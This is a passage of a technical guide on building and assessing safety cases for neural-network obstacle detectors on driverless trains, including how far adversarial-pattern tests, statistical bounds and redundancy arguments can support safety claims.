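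A failed attack is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how good the search was. Suppose an assessor initially gives a 50% chance that some patch can hide a person from the detector. If the tester's search would find such a patch 90% of the time and comes back empty-handed, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%.

If the search would find an existing weakness only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that there is one only to 44%. In practice, nobody knows how often a search would succeed. Running the same attack on detectors with known weaknesses gives a rough estimate, but those detectors may be easier to fool than the one under test.

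Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) likewise write in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that training with attacks can effectively reveal a lack of robustness but can't prove robustness. This makes attacks a good tool for finding faults early. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend searching for adversarial examples before starting the long statistical tests of an obstacle detector, because a fault found during those tests means retraining the network and repeating the tests. Their adversarial examples can occur without an attacker, as when the network recognises one of two similar vehicles standing on a level crossing as an obstacle but not the other.

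### What 300 trials without a miss can show

A tester who runs 300 attack trials without a single success can calculate an upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no success is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

If an attack never succeeds in about 300 trials, its success rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other numbers of trials, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

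The bound holds for trials whose patterns and scenes are drawn in the same way. If all 300 trials are frames from one approach, they amount to little more than a single trial, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 95%.

An attacker looks for a pattern that works rather than drawing one at random. Suppose five of 1,000 candidate patterns hide a person every time. If the tester picks a pattern at random for each of the 300 trials, there is a 22% chance that none of the five turns up. The 1% bound is correct for random patterns, which succeed 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who tries all 1,000 on a similar detector and keeps one that works will succeed every time, so the 300 trials give no bound on this attacker's success rate.

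Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define a network's failure probability using the probability that each possible input occurs in service. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile. The failure probability is their sum over all the inputs on which the network is wrong. An attack test can identify some of those inputs, but it can't measure how likely they are to occur in service.

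Failure-free service doesn't solve this either. The statistical method of Zhao and colleagues assumes a constant operational profile, and they call changes to that profile a major challenge for every argument from field experience. An attacker who puts up an adversarial pattern changes the profile deliberately. A detector with ten years of good service on a line has been tested only on what stood beside the line in those years, which probably didn't include the pattern.

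Robustness tests and proofs still have a role in the method of Zhao and colleagues. An assessor begins with a cautious partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the network fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. Evidence from development can justify this belief, and failure-free operation then strengthens it. The method assumes the worst case that fits the stated belief, so an assessor gains nothing by guessing what the evidence leaves open. Experts must still judge how much confidence a particular robustness result justifies.

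### When only a proof is enough

Few engineers say outright that only guarantees count as safety evidence, but Marko and colleagues come close. They turn to formal verification to prove robustness, though they add that it scales poorly to networks of realistic size. The view is right for claims such as "no patch of this size hides a person", which only a proof can establish because no test can cover every patch.

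Most of a safety case consists of other claims, though, and a proof of robustness doesn't give a failure rate either. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the link between robustness and failure rate with inputs that lie along a line. A verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same within a short stretch around each test input. If these stretches cover 99% of the line and every input is equally likely, the network fails at most 1% of the time. This limit holds only if the tool has no faults and the correct answer never changes within a stretch.

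Camera images are far from this ideal. The earlier tram images had 1,555,200 colour values. A proof that allows each value to move by 0.05 in either direction covers a tenth of each value's range, and therefore only 0.1^1,555,200 of all possible images. Proofs for a million images would still cover practically none of them. A camera could record only a minute fraction of all possible images, but nobody can say how much of that fraction the proofs cover.

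An authority that accepted only guarantees would have no acceptable evidence for most people in the images, because the best certified detector's guarantees cover only a minority of objects with a patch on them. It would also be stricter with neural networks than with brakes or computers, for which railways accept statistical failure rates.

### How a freight train's risk assessment relies on independence

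Attack results can matter most where a safety case multiplies small probabilities. The risk assessment by Gleirscher and colleagues for driverless freight trains reaches a tolerable rate of dangerous misses with cameras alone, using detectors that each miss 4% of obstacles. It has five steps:

1. The analysts draw up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which one detection module could report a clear track when an obstacle is present.
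2. They test each of the module's two channels for kinds of obstacle it never recognises.
3. They test whether the two channels fail independently.
4. They calculate the module's probability of missing an obstacle, using a probabilistic model of its components.
5. They combine three modules and calculate the rate for the whole system.

One channel in each module is a neural network. The other uses image processing without machine learning, or a network trained differently. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and signals an error if the two keep disagreeing. A further voter compares the three modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. The train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

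Gleirscher and colleagues assume that a train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice in 24 hours. The table follows from their inputs.

| | Probability of a miss | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (0.04²) | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules (0.0016³) | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Limit | | 10⁻⁷ |

The paper's figure of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module doesn't match its own inputs, but the final figure is correct and almost 300 times better than the limit. That final figure applies to trains at up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera systems on faster trains. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues judge in a longer technical report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), that a trustworthy safety demonstration for driverless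 high-speed passenger trains isn't feasible today.

No test could confirm the final figure directly. Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 4.1 obstacles in a billion would take about 730 million encounters without a miss. One train encountering two obstacles a day would need a million years to reach that number. The figure instead comes from multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the events are independent.

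In the second step, the analysts draw pictures of obstacles at random from a large database instead of looking for attacks. They draw until every kind that the network distinguishes has come up, and then continue long enough that an unknown kind would probably have come up too. A kind that makes up one picture in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 draws. But if the database contains no picture of a person behind an adversarial pattern, more draws will not find one.

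The independence test has a similar gap. For each test image, the analysts identify the pixels that were essential to each channel's output and use a standard statistical test to check whether the two sets are related. If they are, the network has to be retrained or redesigned. Two channels that rely on different parts of a person can still both miss her, for instance because she wears dark clothes at night. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a hard case is likely to defeat both channels of a redundant system. Even if the channels are independent on all the test images, that is not evidence that they would be independent on images made to fool them.

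Gleirscher and colleagues consider fog, snow and sandstorms as causes that could affect both channels. They argue that at least one camera would detect that its image had become useless and report a fault, which stops the train. A printed pattern leaves the image sharp, so this protection doesn't help. They also point out that under EN 50129, redundancy is accepted as an argument only against random hardware faults, which is one reason they turn to UL 4600. A pattern that fools a detector once will probably fool it again, so the failure isn't random.

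### What happens when detectors share an attack

Suppose three detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three miss the same obstacle with a probability of

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion. Now suppose someone puts up a pattern that makes the first detector miss a person 90% of the time. When the first misses her, the second does so 60% of the time, and when both miss her, the third also does so 60% of the time. The probability that all three miss her is

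0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.32.

These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation applies whatever the values. It needs the probability that a detector fails given that the others have already failed, and measuring each detector separately doesn't provide that.

At a miss probability of 0.32, the freight train would reach its limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour if it met a person hidden by such a pattern once in 3.2 million hours, or about 370 years of continuous running. That seems rare enough for one train, but in a fleet of 100 it means one such encounter every 3.7 years, which a single malicious person could cause by printing the pattern.

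The transfer tests by Liu and colleagues and by Shekhar and colleagues showed that an attack built for one real network works on others to varying degrees. The conventional channel in each freight-train module may well resist a pattern built for neural networks. But all six channels receive camera images of the same scene, so the applicant has to measure the pattern's effect on them.

To measure the joint miss rate, the tester optimises one pattern against all the detectors together, including the conventional ones where possible, and runs every recording through all of them. If the first detector misses 180 of 200 people, the second misses 108 of those 180, and the third misses 65 of those 108, the joint miss rate is 65 in 200, or 0.325. A random pattern again serves as the control. A low joint rate would be useful evidence that the redundancy also works under this attack, but it wouldn't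 justify multiplying the individual rates for untested attacks.

### Which claims attack results can affect

| Claim in a safety case | Why |
|---|---|
| **Adversarial results can support it** | |
| A printed pattern can make this detector miss a person before the braking point | One controlled success is enough |
| At least 95% of people remain detected under this set of patterns, in scenes like those tested | Enough independent trials give a bound for these patterns |
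| The new version withstands this type of attack better than the old one | The tester can compare them, using new patterns for each version |
| **Adversarial results can only weaken it** | |
| No pattern up to 0.6 m wide hides a person | A success refutes it, but only a proof could establish it |
| The detectors fail independently | A shared attack refutes it, but a failed one covers only the patterns tried |
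| Only an expert with months to spare could fool the detector | A quick success by a beginner refutes it, but a slow expert may simply have missed an easier way |
| **Adversarial results cannot touch it** | |
| The detector misses at most 1% of people in ordinary service | This depends on how often each situation occurs |
| Recall in heavy rain is sufficient | This needs images of rain, since attacks haven't proved a reliable substitute |
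| People will try such an attack less than once in ten years | This depends on people's motives and opportunities |

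## Writing and assessing the safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this locomotive is acceptably safe in this yard", which engineers split into narrower claims until a test, a calculation or a document can support each one. They often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a tree diagram with separate symbols for claims, the reasoning that splits them, evidence, context and assumptions.

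The meaning of a claim depends on its context: "The detector finds 95% of people" is a different claim for a floodlit yard than for a main line at night. A claim could also be false even if the evidence is sound, and specialists call the reasons for such doubts defeaters. For instance, if a tester made every pattern with the same attack method, another method might still fool the detector. The writer should record this doubt next to the claim and either answer it or mark it as unresolved.

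Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, follow a rule suggested by the computer scientist John Rushby that only the lowest claims may generalise from test results, and every higher claim must follow logically from the ones beneath it. Under this rule, anyone who concludes that a detector is robust because ten adversarial patterns failed to fool it must state what has to be true of all other patterns.

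Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the safety requirement for a learned component as a contract:

for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, M(i) for the component's output, and G for the guarantees the output must meet. Burton lists sensitivity to adversarial examples among the properties a guarantee can cover. An applicant can instead use A to exclude attacks, by assuming that nobody displays an adversarial pattern near the track. The detector then fulfils its contract even if such a pattern defeats it every time, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the assumption will hold in service.

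### The safe.trAIn project's list of concerns

The German project safe.trAIn produced an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. Its method, the "landscape of AI safety concerns", starts with a list of known ways machine learning can make a system less safe. Zeller and Schnitzer name 22 concerns and describe the evidence for each.

| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
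| Tests of the trained network | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Checks on the data | Discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate splitting into training and test sets |
| Reviews and documents | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation; untrustworthy data sources; missing understanding of the data; poor model design choices; inappropriate transparency to stakeholders |
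| Established software practice, hardware tests and field tests | Integration issues; hardware issues; operational data issues |
| Mitigation not shown | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| Considered irrelevant | Concept drift |

The project had a theoretical argument about synthetic data, but couldn't demonstrate that the gap between artificial and real images was harmless. It would have needed two things to deal with corner cases: methods for finding them within the operational design domain, and a reliable way for the train to recognise scenes unlike its training data. It did no work on uncertainty. The literature has methods for detecting data drift, a change over time in what the camera records, but the project hadn't applied them to its train.

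Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss concept drift because people won't evolve during the lifetime of a train. But people's clothes will change, which would count as data drift, and that problem remains open. The gap in corner cases also matters for security, since an adversarial pattern is a corner case created deliberately.

### From a concern to a threshold

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) explains how the project turns a concern into something an assessor can check. A team of experts breaks the concern down into goals for the particular train. For each goal, the team writes a "verifiable requirement", which the evidence either meets or doesn't. The team then chooses a metric or a countermeasure and the stage of development at which to apply it. If the result falls short, the developers improve the system and measure again.

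Inaccurate labels are a simple example. One person marking the track in an image may colour only the metal rails, while another colours the whole track bed. Labelling staff must therefore pass a test on the guidelines, and a human inspector must review more than x% of the labels. A third requirement limits how much the network's accuracy may change when the developers train it on deliberately inaccurate labels. Some requirements have no metric. To guard against poor design choices, for example, at least n independent experts must approve the reasons for each choice.

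The project applied the same steps to the "lack of robustness" of its track detector, a segmentation network.

| Goal | Verifiable requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness to adversarial attacks isn't relevant for this train | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve an argument for this |
| The detector withstands the difficult conditions in the operational design domain | Mean IoU reaches a set threshold for each condition |
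| A search reveals no unknown weaknesses | Mean IoU reaches a set threshold on the images from the search |

The conditions are sensor noise, bad lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes. Each threshold should reflect how likely and how severe the condition is, but Schnitzer and colleagues leave the values as symbols, so a later applicant can copy the form of the argument but gets no figures from it.

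The robustness evidence also relies on altered images, because real images of every condition are scarce. The method alters ordinary images, for instance by changing their brightness and contrast. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that someone must justify that the altered images represent reality. The project couldn't show that this concern, the synthetic data problem, was under control.

### Why the project left out attacks

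Schnitzer and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks for two reasons. The project's risk analysis rated the likelihood that someone would create adversarial examples to hijack the system as negligible. They also say the benefit of testing and hardening a network against attacks is questionable "even among academia".

They give no data or calculation for the likelihood, which a published pattern could suddenly change. To support their claim that the benefit is doubtful, they cite the 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner introduced their attack. That paper showed that stronger attacks could break a defence that had seemed to work, which is a reason to improve the tests.

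The exclusion matters for a track detector because the search for obstacles may depend on the detected track. It is also at odds with the project's own description of its development process. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) state in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* that developers must collect adversarial examples when they prepare the data.

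Still, the safety case states the exclusion of attacks as a separate goal, so an assessor can find it and reject it. The wording needs care, because Schnitzer and colleagues also use "adversarial conditions" for bad weather and dirty lenses. A reader searching the safety case for "adversarial" could conclude that it covers attacks.

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method doesn't estimate how likely the train is to cause harm, and part of a concern can get lost when a team splits it into goals. The project wrote and assessed its example safety case for only some functions, so the example doesn't show that a real train would be approved this way.

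### A pedestrian-braking system in a simulator

Road engineers have published more complete examples. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method whose six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The developers produce 34 documents and other items of evidence, and each stage ends with an argument.

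SMIRK works on country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian in view. Its safety case still became large. Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority and left out deliberate attacks because ISO 21448 excludes them.

The SMIRK safety case's requirement to identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 m reuses a figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. SMIRK's developers then checked that the system could achieve it. Their check shows that the threshold was feasible, but not that missing 7% of pedestrians is acceptable.

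SMIRK also contains an anomaly monitor, a second network that rejects detections unlike the training images. It is meant to stop the car braking for objects such as traffic cones. The table shows results on the independent test images.

| | Limit | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

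SMIRK meets the limit on false detections only with the monitor, but the monitor makes it miss about 18 times as many pedestrians. Over all distances, the monitor added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were of the only adult man in these images, a construction worker. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, so the monitor may have rejected him because his work clothes were unlike theirs.

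This is a concern for railways, where many of the people on the track are workers. A person wearing an adversarial pattern also looks unlike the training images, so a monitor of this kind could reject a correct detection, although Borg and colleagues didn't test this.

In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. Both collisions count as passes, because the tests require only that emergency braking begins. An assessor who reads the pass rate but not the wording of the requirement would miss the collisions.

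### From an accident to a missed frame

Salay and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from a possible accident down to the error rate in single frames. In their example, a car fails to brake because its lidar detector misses a stopped car ahead. They calculated that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at 10 frames per second, could be enough to cause a collision. The tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, so for the interruption to last that long, the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 in an approach.

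They measured the detector's miss rate per frame in a public dataset, separately for ordinary and crowded scenes.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the total but account for most of the risk, largely because so few frames were available to test. The two kinds of scene together give a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

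The final figure for this hazard is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, so it can't be compared directly with the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour used for freight trains. Salay and colleagues assume one approach to a junction every 500 m, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h. Their bound therefore corresponds to at most one collision in about 125 hours of driving. They deliberately made it pessimistic by assuming a stopped car at every junction and counting every approach with 14 misses as a crash. An assessor should still check the units before comparing such figures.

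The calculation also assumes that the detector's misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual-looking cars, which the detector may miss frame after frame. An attack would have the same effect. If a pattern hid the stopped car throughout one approach in 1,000, the probability of a dangerous interruption would be at least 10⁻³, ten times their bound.

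Their structure is still a good model for claims about attacks. It uses the brakes and the tracker, rather than an example, to derive how many frames an attack has to suppress before anyone is in danger.

### A fragment for driverless shunting

The following fragment applies these ideas to a driverless locomotive that moves wagons around a yard at up to 25 km/h. All thresholds are illustrative. At top speed, the locomotive needs 34 m to stop, plus 7 m if one second passes before the brakes act. The system must therefore confirm a person at 41 m or more, and the claims use 45 m to leave a small margin.

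| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The locomotive hits a person on the track |
| Context | One yard, in daylight or under floodlights; camera at the leading end; braking at 0.7 m/s² |
| Attacker | Has no access to the network; prints one pattern up to 0.6 m wide and puts it on clothing or a parked wagon |
| Claim 1 | Without a pattern, the system confirms a person at 45 m or more in at least 99% of approaches |
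| Claim 2 | With a pattern made as the test plan describes, it does so in at least 95% of approaches |
| Test for claim 1 | 300 independent approaches to a dummy, with no misses |
| Test for claim 2 | 60 separately optimised patterns with one approach each, with no misses; matched runs without a pattern and with a random one |
| Remaining doubt | Larger patterns, light aimed at the lens, attacks on track detection, low sun, an attacker who keeps only the best of many patterns |
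| Non-AI measures | A fence whose gates stop the locomotive when they open; separate equipment that enforces the speed limit |

The testers have white-box access and optimise the patterns against the detector and the tracker together. This makes the test harder than an attack by the assumed attacker, which is useful because that attacker's skill is only an estimate. The numbers of approaches are based on the statistical limits of what failure-free trials can show.

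The assessor should question the context as closely as the tests. If the locomotive brakes but the wagons don't, deceleration might fall to 0.3 m/s². The train would then need about 87 m to stop, including the delay, so confirming a person at 45 m would be far too late.

Low sun is on the list of doubts because an attack and bad light can reinforce each other. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports an experiment in which an altered stop sign combined with severe sun glare kept a car's perception outside its safety margins as the car approached. Small changes in the sun's height had a large effect. The applicant should run some test approaches towards a low sun or stop driverless shunting when the sun is low.

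### Rewording the claim after a successful attack

Suppose 59 of the 60 patterns fail to hide the dummy, but one keeps it undetected until the locomotive is 12 m away. With one miss in 60 approaches, the tests support a detection rate of only about 92%, at 95% confidence. The applicant could replace "95%" with "92%" in claim 2 and change nothing else.

The new sentence would be statistically correct, but it wouldn't make anyone safer. When the testers repeat the approach ten times with the successful pattern, the detector misses the dummy nine times. An attacker would print this pattern and ignore the other 59.

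The applicant has to state the weakness and base the protection on something else. Claim 2 could become:

> A printed pattern 0.6 m wide can prevent the system from confirming a person's presence in time to stop the locomotive. The safety case does not rely on the camera to protect people when such patterns are present. While the locomotive runs without a driver, the fence and gates keep people off the tracks. When staff have to enter, a driver takes control.

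Claim 1 still holds, because the successful attack provides no evidence about people without a pattern. The new claim needs its own evidence, such as inspections of the fence, the failure rate of the gate contacts and records of trespassers. Railways have long experience with this kind of evidence.

A lower speed limit would help support the claim but would not be enough on its own. At 10 km/h, the locomotive stops within about 8 m, so it would have stopped before reaching this dummy. However, another pattern might prevent detection until the locomotive is 5 m away, which is less than that stopping distance.

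The manufacturer could also retrain the detector on the successful pattern. That pattern couldn't then serve as evidence for the new version, because AMLAS requires verification data that hasn't influenced the training in any way. The testers would need 60 new patterns, and the matched runs would have to show that the detector still finds people without a pattern.

### The assessor's questions

An independent assessor should ask the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later answers worthless.

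1. Did the applicant fix the attacker before the tests? The threat model should have a version number and a date earlier than the first test run. If the applicant excluded attacks as too unlikely, the assessor should ask who made that estimate, from what information, and what would change it.
2. Were the attacks adaptive? They should target everything between the camera and the brakes that could stop them, including the tracker and any monitor.
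3. Is the tested model the deployed one? Identical network parameters aren't enough, because the confidence threshold, image size, tracker and monitor also affect the result. SMIRK's monitor alone multiplied the misses by 18. Zeller and colleagues test the network on its own, then within the full software, on the train's hardware and finally on the track. A result from one stage may not hold at the next.
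4. Who chose the threshold, and why? A good answer starts with the stopping distance or the number of frames the tracker needs. It is a poor answer that the detector happened to achieve the figure, or that it appeared in a guideline. The assessor should also check whether the applicant chose the threshold before seeing the results.
5. What triggers a retest? The safety case should name the events, the person who watches for them and a deadline.

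The assessor can't answer these questions by reading documents alone. The assessor can pick one important claim, trace it to the original recordings and recount the missed detections. A second team that fully knows the defences can then make a few adversarial patterns of its own. If one of these fools the detector within days, when the applicant's team found none that worked in months, the assessor has good reason to doubt the applicant's other attack results too.

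### Retraining and new attacks after approval

Railway operators usually update safety-critical software only every few months or years because reassessment takes a long time. Zeller and colleagues expect learned components to change more often. They list problems found in operation, changes in the surroundings and new legal requirements as reasons for an update. A newly published attack is another reason, even though the train and the line have not changed.

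They also want the train to monitor itself for unfamiliar situations and to collect data for the next version. This may catch a strange pattern once the camera has seen it, but it can't warn the operator about a newly published pattern that the camera hasn't seen, so a person has to follow the research.

Zeller and colleagues consider it an open challenge to determine how much of the old evidence an assessor can reuse after a change. The argument by Salay and colleagues provides a partial answer. When the detector changes, the structure of the argument stays the same and the test images remain usable. The developers measure the miss rates per frame again and use them to recalculate the figures higher in the argument. Attack tests take more work because they require new patterns.

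For the shunting locomotive, the list of triggers could look like this.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | Both claims, with new patterns; old patterns only as an extra check |
| New confidence threshold, tracker or monitor | Recorded approaches first, then new patterns made against the changed system |
| New camera, lens or mounting height | Pixel sizes, then both physical tests |
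| Higher speed, heavier wagons or another yard | The stopping distance and the thresholds, then the tests |
| Newly published attack | The feasibility rating and a digital test on the deployed version; a physical trial if the digital attack works |
| Suspicious pattern found in the yard | A trial with the pattern itself, and a review of recordings from the time it was there |

The operator also has to decide in advance what to do between learning of an attack and getting the retest result. The safety case could allow the test team ten working days for the digital test. Until the team has a result, a driver would control the locomotive whenever people are inside the fence.
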